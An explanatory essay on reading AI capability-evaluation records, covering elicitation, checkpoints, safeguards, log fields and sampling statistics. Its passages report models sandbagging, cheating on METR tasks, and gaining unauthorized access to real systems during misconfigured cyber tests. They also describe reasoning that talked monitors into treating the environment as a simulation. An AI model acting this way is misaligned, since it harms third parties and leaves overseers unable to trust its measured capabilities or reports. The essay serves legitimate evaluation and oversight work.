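# How to judge the rigor of an AI capability evaluation from its records

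## What a record of an evaluation shows and what it leaves open

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluations that draw the most scrutiny concern abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Major developers run these tests before releasing a model, and they publish results in an accompanying document called a system card, model card or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of these reports, gives two reasons for publishing: the results are evidence for the developer's safety claims, and outsiders can examine the methods.

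Evaluation results matter because developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. If an evaluation misses a capability that meets one of these thresholds, the safeguards for it won't be applied. OpenAI wrote in the same document that, until then, its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, so that confidence depended on the measurements.

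Safety arguments still depend on claims that models lack certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts its argument about misaligned models from the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). The first limitation it lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers existing tests of these capabilities weak because models probably recognize that they are being tested, may not have shown their full ability, and could be underperforming on purpose.

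### The inference behind "no dangerous capability"

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could do harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and trigger some response if it succeeds. If the model fails, developers assume that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this assumption needs three others to hold:

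- The evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm.
- The proxy tasks are necessary steps. A model that fails the proxy must be unable to do the real thing, so an unforeseen alternative path breaks the argument.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's ability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For human misuse, evaluators need only elicit more from the model than attackers could, and they can give themselves advantages, for instance by fine-tuning a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. When the threat is a model acting on its own, there are no human attackers to compare against. Evaluators would need to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim to have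 done so. They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and to halt development where the defense is inadequate. The halt is a far more contentious proposal than the diagnosis, but even readers who reject it can use the list to check which of the three assumptions a developer has tried to support in a system card.

The elicitation assumption is the hardest to check from outside because a published score rarely shows how much effort the evaluators put into elicitation, how competent they were, which prompts and tools they gave the model, or how large its token budget was (the limit on the text it may read and write in one attempt).

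An evaluation's result can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and a loop in which to act. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

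AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review by Zach Stein-Perlman, collects more cases. On its one AI research test, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 for a single attempt and about 0.72 after recalculating for several attempts. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, a nonprofit evaluator, got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's are not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but an outsider cannot tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap came from differences in tools, budget, skill or scoring. He acknowledges that he cherry-picked his examples, so they show how large the effect can be but are weak evidence of its usual size.

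### Four kinds of record

The least detailed record is a single sentence stating the conclusion. For example, OpenAI stated in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluation results and determined that neither model reached High in any category. Such a sentence shows that the company considered the question and publicly committed to an answer, which matters if the answer later proves wrong, but by itself it doesn't settle any of the four hidden variables.

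A developer's promises about its methods help only a little more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework in which the developer promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools to avoid underestimating its models. The raters gave it 50% on that point because the developer listed techniques without showing that they would match a real attacker's efforts.

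A table of scores also shows which tests the developer ran and how the model did on them. A reader can then compare the model with its predecessors, or with human experts if the developer gives a human baseline. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format, asks developers to report each score with its metric and prompting configuration so that others can repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, lists questions that even such a table leaves open, including whether the developer tested the model it released or an earlier version, and whether it ran evaluations that it never reported.

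A table of scores also needs an interpretation, which developers often leave out. For example, according to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's o3 card reported four biology tests. OpenAI described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, and it did not explain which scores would have led it to a different classification. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least separate the evaluations that bear on each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so a reader can see which results the decision was based on.

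A run log is the automatic record of an evaluation's settings, inputs, outputs, scores and resource use. A full log includes transcripts, which record each attempt step by step. With a log, a reader can check the prompts, tools and token limit, and can often see whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool crashed. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) lists what an outsider needs to replay a decision: the inputs at that point, the random seed (or stated bounds on the randomness), and an identifier for the run. Solozobov also asks for any cues from which the model could have recognized the test, and for the record of its reasoning, so that an analyst can judge whether those cues affected its behavior.

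An evaluation can be lazy even if its log is complete. The log shows what the evaluators tried, but readers have to judge for themselves what better evaluators would have tried.

A record may describe outside testing only briefly, and in the developer's words rather than the testers'. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic supports its finding on AI research ability with the line "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That line leaves open who tested the model, for how long and with what access.

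SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a much fuller record. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse risk, gives the dates when it received access (October 26) and delivered its final report (November 13). It describes the variants it tested, including one with no biological safeguards, and explains that OpenAI offered suggestions on elicitation while SecureBio kept control of the methods. It also reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. These details let a reader rule out some innocent explanations for a low score, such as the model knowing the answer but refusing to give it. They leave open whether eighteen days were enough and whether another team would have got more out of the model. Such detail has been uncommon. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts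 of interest and the access they had.

### How far a trace should move a reader

A long, detailed record can still be weak evidence of care. What counts is how often careful evaluators leave a given trace compared with careless ones. The comparison is a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

odds of care after seeing the trace = odds before × (share of careful evaluations that leave it ÷ share of careless evaluations that leave it)

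Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a reader starts with a 50% belief that an evaluation was careful. If 95% of careful evaluations and 90% of careless ones leave a record that a test took place, the ratio is about 1.06, and finding that record raises the reader's belief to about 51%. Now suppose the reader instead finds something that 60% of careful evaluators leave and only 10% of careless ones do, perhaps an account of failed attempts that the evaluators traced to a broken tool and then reran. The ratio is 6, and the reader's belief rises to about 86%. The account of reruns is much stronger evidence of care than the record that a test took place, even though many careful teams never write one.

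Careless evaluators are twice as likely as careful ones to leave no record at all (10% against 5%), so a missing record should lower belief that the evaluator was careful from 50% to about 33%. The mere existence of a record should barely raise that belief.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to the results of red teaming, which is testing by attack. Kaur shows that an attack method's success rate, though often used to judge the method, is the wrong figure, because the evidence from a failed attack also depends on how often the method succeeds against safe models. In Kaur's illustration, a method succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the method instead succeeded 85% of the time against safe models, a failure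 would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case.

There are also no base rates for how often rigorous or careless evaluations leave a given trace in their records, so a reader has to estimate them, mostly by asking whether a hurried team could have produced the same page. A hurried team could list benchmark names, but it probably could not have produced one finding in SecureBio's report. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA-synthesis screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The finding concerns safeguards more than capability, but evaluators who make little effort seldom find a fault that the developer then has to fix.

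### Why a failure needs more support than a success

A rule-in result is a success that shows a model has a capability. A rule-out result is a low score that a developer presents as evidence that the model lacks one. The evaluators' care matters far more for rule-out results. A model that breaks into a test network can break into that network, however careless the evaluators were. Barnett and Thiergart describe such a success as a lower bound on the model's ability. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because better tools or further training might have turned it into a success.

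Suppose, again for illustration, that a reader gives a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that the test never produces a false success. The model fails. If the test would have detected the capability 90% of the time, the remaining probability is

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

If it would have detected the capability only 30% of the time, the remaining probability is

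(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23%.

The published score could be the same zero in both cases.

This calculation can be combined with the earlier one by assuming that careful evaluations have the 90% detection rate, careless ones have the 30% rate, and care does not depend on whether the model has the capability. After the failed test, a reader who has only the bare record, and is 51% confident that the evaluation was careful, should put the probability that the model has the capability at about 14%. A reader who has also found the account of reruns, and is 86% confident of care, should put it at about 7%, half as high, even though the score is the same.

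Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations give no strong evidence that a capability is missing, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal. This seems too strong as a general claim. A fall from 30% to 4% is strong evidence if the 90% chance of detection is right, and Kaur calculates cases in which a clean result is informative. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result changes the odds little, multiplying them by 0.77. Kaur compares rates of harmful output, not the presence of an ability, but in both cases failing to find something is informative if a competent search would very likely have found it. The objection still applies to the 90%, which is a guess unless someone has tested how often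 the evaluation detects an ability known to be present. A model that underperforms on purpose would also lower that chance, possibly without the evaluators noticing.

### The case for giving a bare record some credit

Three arguments suggest that a bare record deserves more than the 51% above.

The 95% and 90% figures compare careful evaluators with careless ones, all of whom ran a test. Some developers may not test at all, which leaves the 30% prior unchanged, while even the poor test in the example lowers it to 23%. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand a record, since its existence alone distinguishes developers who test from those who do not. Its existence becomes less informative as more developers publish evaluations. Kaur writes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deployment, so the existence of a record no longer distinguishes these laboratories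 from one another.

Because of this asymmetry, a success needs no proof of effort. In November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in both biology and AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for admitting the self-improvement finding instead of dodging it. Readers can act on findings like these without auditing OpenAI's elicitation, but they do need to trust that the successes were real. A model can pass because the answers leaked into its training data or because the scoring script had a flaw. If false successes happened 5% of the time, a pass on the weak test from the example would raise the 30% prior only to 72%. A success also establishes only a minimum level of capability. A finding of High in biology leaves open whether the model reaches Critical, and a claim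 that it doesn't is a rule-out claim that needs the same evidence as any other.

Stein-Perlman, otherwise a critic of these reports, argues that weak elicitation can be fine when a model is far below the danger threshold. A full evaluation may then waste money, and may not even be informative if the model scores near zero. The developer can instead run a strictly easier version of the test, which a model would pass well before it passed the real one, or leave a safety buffer wide enough to cover whatever the weak elicitation missed. The CyberSecEval 2 episode partly supports this argument. The first result was too low by a factor of twenty, yet AI Lab Watch notes that the model had no dangerous cyber capability. The evaluation's conclusion was still true because the margin for error was so large.

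Stein-Perlman attaches conditions to relying on a buffer. A developer more or less has to use the basic techniques (fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning, simple tools) whatever the buffer, because they can add so much capability. Even the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. The full evaluation also has to be ready by the time the model gets close to the dangerous capability, or the developer must be prepared to pause until it is. Barnett and Thiergart are more skeptical, since they know of no method for predicting how much more training it would take for a model to go from showing a harmless warning sign to having the dangerous capability itself.

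The argument that distance from a threshold excuses a light evaluation has also become much less widely applicable since 2025. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated its main reasoning model as High in biology while conceding that it had no definitive evidence the model met the definition. That is sensible when a developer can't rule a capability out, because the safeguards are applied anyway and the argument over elicitation matters less. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 level) and claiming a rule-out only for novel ones (CB-2). Distance can still excuse a light evaluation at these higher thresholds, but only if the developer says where the threshold lies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's next system card, agreed with the company that the model fell short of CB-2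 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have triggered it.

Even when a record gives a number, that number can be close to the threshold. Anthropic reported that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. By November, according to thezvi, METR was estimating that the speed-up inside Anthropic with a later internal model was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate of 1.9 is so close to a doubling that a modest measurement error could put the company on either side of the threshold.

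## Reading the run log: which model, which test, and why attempts failed

A model can score low on an ability it has if the evaluators tested an early version of the model, used an unusual form of the test, or ran the test in a broken environment. Developers rarely publish whole run logs, but a reader who knows what one contains can tell which of these explanations a table of scores doesn't rule out.

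### What a run log contains

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. Inspect writes a log for each task it runs, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields. These are the most useful ones for judging an evaluation:

| Part of the log | What Inspect records | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, settings, and any calls that fell back to a different model | Whether the safety claim concerns the same model |
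| Task | Name, version, options, the questions used, and the revision of the code | Whether the evaluators ran the standard test, and all of it |
| Prompts and scaffold | The input for each attempt, and the prompting and tool code with its settings | How the evaluators asked, and what they gave the model to work with |
| Limits | The most tokens, messages, time or money that one attempt may use | Whether attempts could have ended too early |
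| Resource use | Tokens used, per attempt and in total | How much of the allowance the model spent |
| Scores | The score for each attempt, the grader's explanation, and later corrections | Whether the grading makes sense |
| Errors | The error that stopped an attempt, and errors before any retry | Whether the software failed instead of the model |
| Transcript | Messages and other events, in order | What the model tried |

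Each log has an overall status, which UK AISI's *Log Files* tells analysts to check before they use the results. The status is easy to misread because "success" means only that the run finished, and the model may still have failed every question.

The average score can cover fewer attempts than a reader expects, because Inspect leaves out any attempt that the grader marks as unscored. If 100 attempts produce 30 passes, 30 failures and 40 crashes marked as unscored, the log will show an average of 50%. Counting the crashes as failures would lower it to 30%. Inspect gives the number of scored and unscored attempts next to the average, so a reader can see the problem in the log but not from the published score alone.

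The top of a log lists the limits the evaluators set at launch. Inspect lets them change the limits during a run, so it is safer to read the limit recorded with each attempt. The log also identifies the code revision and flags any uncommitted changes. If that flag is on, someone who downloads the same revision may get a different program from the one that produced the score.

Logs can take up several gigabytes, so Inspect can load the header alone, which has the settings and overall scores but no transcripts. A reader can check the model name, task version and limits from the header, but can't tell why a particular attempt failed. Even a full log can be incomplete, because by default Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error.

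Evaluators sometimes correct a score after the run. Inspect keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason. UK AISI's documentation gives the example of correcting a score because of a bug in an automatic grader. If nobody has forged the log or withheld unfavorable logs, such a correction is usually a sign of care, because someone probably had to look at the attempt to notice that the grader was wrong.

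### Which checkpoint the evaluators tested

The name in the model field can refer to many checkpoints, which are saved states of a model from different points in its development. Developers often give outside testers an early checkpoint because the final one isn't ready. If training continues after the test, the published score is for an earlier version than the one people will use.

UK AISI has tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer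 checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never finished it.

UK AISI concluded that its capability estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model. This matters most for results used to rule out a capability. In UK AISI's first report, Claude Mythos Preview had not finished Cooling Tower, but a later version under the same name did. A system card that relies on a failed test should identify the checkpoint tested and explain how it differs from the released model. If it does differ, the developer also needs some reason to believe that the later training added little, such as results from a quick rerun of the hardest tasks on the final version.

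### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this task, even though it completed 6 and the older one completed 3. If the two were equally good, chance alone would divide the 9 successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.37).

Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and about 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

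The newer checkpoint was probably still the stronger one. UK AISI had other results, and the newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, although that comparison is also weak by itself. If the first checkpoint had ten attempts, a change from 0 to 3 completions gives p ≈ 0.21. When attempts are expensive, the average number of steps completed is a better measure than completions because it distinguishes a model that stopped at step 31 from one that stopped at step 3.

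A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%, and an attacker who can retry would find a one-in-four success rate very useful. After 60 straight failures, the bound falls to about 5%.

More attempts at the same tasks reduce only part of the uncertainty. UK AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts need. Its estimates for the strongest models depend on six tasks of eight hours or more. If UK AISI ran each of those six tasks a hundred times, it would learn a lot about them but little about how the models would do on other long tasks. It therefore resamples both the tasks and the attempts to calculate its error bands. A reader of any log should count both, because twenty attempts at each of ten tasks are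 much less informative about tasks outside the test than one attempt at each of two hundred tasks.

The number of attempts can change along a single line on a graph. In UK AISI's chart of progress through The Last Ones, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 shows the average of 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and of 5 attempts from there to 100 million. UK AISI explains this in the caption and marks the change with a dashed line. Without those notes, a reader could mistake a bend caused by the smaller sample for a change in the model's performance.

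### Whether safeguards were on

A model that refuses a dangerous request gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know the answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safeguards and refuses nothing. A post-mitigation model has been through safety training or has filters on its inputs and outputs.

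A pre-mitigation test shows roughly what a person could do after stealing the model or getting past its protections, so only this test can support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A post-mitigation test shows how well the protections work. It can support a claim that the public version is hard to misuse, but only against the attacks the testers tried.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had disclosed by early 2025 and found that they rarely reported testing models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often those versions refused. Meta said it ran some cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because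 companies gave them access to nothing else. Access has since improved in at least some cases, as SecureBio's 2026 work on an OpenAI model without biological safeguards shows.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter account of the same research, includes a small experiment showing that refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions too harmless to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests for help with a chemical weapon. o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the harmless questions right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who used only the dangerous requests might have concluded that o1 knew as little as Gemini 1.5 Pro, when its knowledge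 was close to GPT-4o's.

"Safeguards off" can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. These models still had their safety training, so they could still refuse. Anthropic distinguishes them from the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in testing. Inspect has no dedicated field for safeguards, but evaluators can describe them in tags or notes. If they haven't, a reader has to search the transcripts for refusals.

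### Which version of the test

Benchmarks often come in several forms under one name. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols, has a single-answer form, where the model picks the one correct option, and a multiple-response form, where it must identify every correct option. OpenAI's report on o3 used the single-answer form, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models on the multiple-response form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes.

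OpenAI's report showed no progress between the two models, but the harder form of the test showed a gain of nine percentage points in a skill that matters for biological weapons. One likely explanation is that both models had reached the ceiling of the easier form, where guessing and eliminating wrong options help a lot. On a question with four options, a guess at the single right answer succeeds 25% of the time, but a guess at the exact set of right answers succeeds less than 7% of the time because there are 15 possible sets.

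The format may not account for the whole change, because OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions. OpenAI disclosed the format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. For another benchmark, ProtocolQA, OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The virology result needed a similar explanation of what the easier format might conceal.

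Comparisons with human experts can go wrong in the same way. The paper added human scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had left them out. But the paper notes that on the virology test, the experts took the multiple-response form and the model took the single-answer form. This mismatch makes the model look better relative to the experts than it is. Overestimating the model is the more cautious error when deciding on safeguards, but it makes the comparison a poor estimate of how the model compares with an expert.

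Differences like these should be visible in an Inspect log from the task version, the options passed to the task and the list of question identifiers. The list also shows whether the evaluators ran the whole test or only a selected range of questions, which Inspect allows. If a score comes from the first 50 questions of a 300-question test, a reader should know that the other 250 exist and whether they are harder, although the score is not necessarily misleading.

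### Why attempts failed

With the right model and the right test, a failed attempt still has several possible causes. They leave different traces:

- The model refused. Inspect shows a count of refusals on screen while a test runs, but it logs them as warnings only if the evaluators turn on that option. A log without these warnings may still contain many refusals.
- The task was broken. A file may have been missing, a tool may have crashed, or the model may have had no working route to its target. Some of these problems appear in the error fields. Others appear only in the transcript, often as the same command failing again and again.
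- The grader was wrong. The transcript ends with a correct answer and the score is still zero.
- The attempt hit a limit. Inspect names the limit that stopped it, and a token limit can matter a great deal: GPT-5.5 fell short of a perfect record on one of UK AISI's longest tasks until the testers removed the cap.
- The model could not do the task. The transcript shows that it had what it needed, made a serious attempt and got the answer wrong.

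Only the last of these is evidence that the model lacks an ability, and that ability may not be the one under test. When the first Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint failed at Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation. Because UK AISI knew where the attempts had stopped, it could warn that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A score of zero for "industrial attack" would have hidden where the model got stuck.

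Broken tests are more common than people expect, even in popular benchmarks. SWE-bench is a coding benchmark from 2023 that uses real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI hired experienced engineers to remove faulty problems. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

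The review missed many flawed tests. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each problem. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had tests that rejected working fixes. Some tests required details that the bug report didn't mention, and others covered only one of several reasonable readings of the report.

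The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500, so a model that wrote a working fix for every bug could still have lost up to 16 points to the grading. The audit also shows that a reader should start with the failures, where errors of this kind are concentrated. As a model improves, it solves the sound problems, and the faulty ones become a larger share of its remaining failures.

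SWE-bench Verified measures coding rather than a dangerous ability, but the same problem can occur in any automatically graded test. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes from memory, so a reader should look at some of the successes too.

### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it. METR (2026) had to decide how to count such attempts when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade publication R&D World reported that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

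METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. The same attempts by Sol gave three very different results:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
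| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. They differ so much partly because long tasks have a large influence on the result, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and judged the model by other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead.

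None of the three rules is right for every purpose. When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model has demonstrated, which suits a claim that the model has an ability. A developer should not rely on that estimate to rule out a dangerous ability, because the model may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on. Leaving the attempts out distorts the result if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks.

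Readers can apply the same three counts to any test where cheating, refusals, crashes or limits leave some attempts in doubt. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 attempts, clearly fails 50, and leaves 30 in doubt. Its score is 20% if the doubtful attempts count as failures, 29% if they are left out, and 50% if they count as successes. All three scores are below a threshold of 60%, so the doubt wouldn't affect the conclusion. If the threshold were 40%, the developer would need to find out what happened in those 30 attempts before claiming that the model is below it.

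This exercise requires someone to have already identified the doubtful attempts. The score field alone may show a cheating attempt as an ordinary pass and a broken tool as an ordinary failure.

### Logs that nobody had read

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its cybersecurity evaluations, which ran in test environments built by an outside partner, had been misconfigured. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, and in three incidents a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

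Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing transcripts from 141,006 past evaluation runs. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Reviewers found transcripts suggesting internet access on the first day, and by the next day they had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, put the delay at roughly three months. The records had existed throughout that time, and searching them took about a day once someone had a reason to look.

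Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The misconfiguration also makes the scores harder to interpret, because in two of the three incidents the model had trouble reaching its intended target inside the test. A failure in those circumstances is more evidence about the environment than about the model, and a reader could not have known this from the score alone.

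The first review was also incomplete because the AI agent that searched the transcripts missed a set from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, whose record had gone unexamined for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

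That result is reassuring but less conclusive than the size of the search suggests. A nearly perfect search would find all four known cases, but a search that misses half of all cases would also find all four about 6% of the time. The four cases were also an easier test than unknown ones, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

Automated review has become necessary because no team could read millions of transcripts. UK AISI offers a tool for this called Inspect Scout, and UK AISI's *Analysis* lists misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that a model recognized the test among the problems a scan can find. But a transcript can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested newer monitors that examine a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents, because the reasoning included an argument that the environment was only a simulation,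 and the monitors accepted it.

Human readers made a similar mistake in July, when Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements. To test the earlier explanation, its researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed.

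The same caution applies to failed attempts. If a model writes that a task is too hard and gives up, the transcript shows that it gave up, but not whether the task was too hard. Finding that out may require running the model again with a hint or a different prompt, which an outsider without access to the model cannot do.

### How many transcripts to read

A reader with access to transcripts can check a random sample of them. If 30 randomly chosen transcripts show no fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is still about 10%. The calculation asks which fault rate would leave only a 5% chance of finding nothing:

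(1 − rate)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives a rate of about 9.5%.

If no transcript has a fault, dividing 3 by the number of transcripts gives the approximate bound, which is about 5% for 60 transcripts and about 1% for 300. If one of the first 30 has a fault, the bound rises to about 15%, and the reader should find out whether the same fault affected other attempts.

These figures assume that the reader recognizes every fault. A reader who notices only half of them should double the bound, so after 30 apparently clean transcripts the fault rate could still be as high as about 19%. The figures also assume that faults are independent, but often they aren't. If one task has a broken tool, every attempt at it will probably fail. Thirty transcripts from three tasks are therefore closer to three observations than to thirty. It is better to read one attempt at each of thirty tasks, chosen by the reader rather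 than the developer.

Finding rare events takes a targeted search, because a random sample will probably miss them. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 30 runs would have had about one chance in 800 of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Faults this rare also hardly affect an average score, however serious they are in other ways.

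To check a result that rules out a capability, a reader should sample the failed attempts, since some may have failed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Suppose a model passes 200 of 1,000 attempts, and a reader checks 30 of the 800 failures and finds that all 30 are genuine. Up to about 10% of the failures, or 80 attempts, could still be ones the model would have passed if nothing else had interfered, so the true score could be as high as 28% rather than 20%. If the developer's threshold is 50%, checking 30 transcripts is enough. If it is 25%, the reader needs to check about 60 failures, and if those are all genuine, the highest plausible score falls to about 24%.

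## Judging how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the capability

Even when a transcript shows that a model made a serious attempt and failed, a reader needs to know what else the evaluators tried, because the model might have succeeded with a clearer prompt or a debugger. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying training computation by five to twenty. A poorly elicited model can therefore look like one trained with far less computation.

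### How elicitation works

Evaluators usually begin with a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, often a helpful-only version. This avoids refusals and most other habits that lower scores. But Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that helpful-only training can correct a habit only if the model shows it during that training. A model that held back on just a few strategically important tasks might never do so during training, and would then keep the habit.

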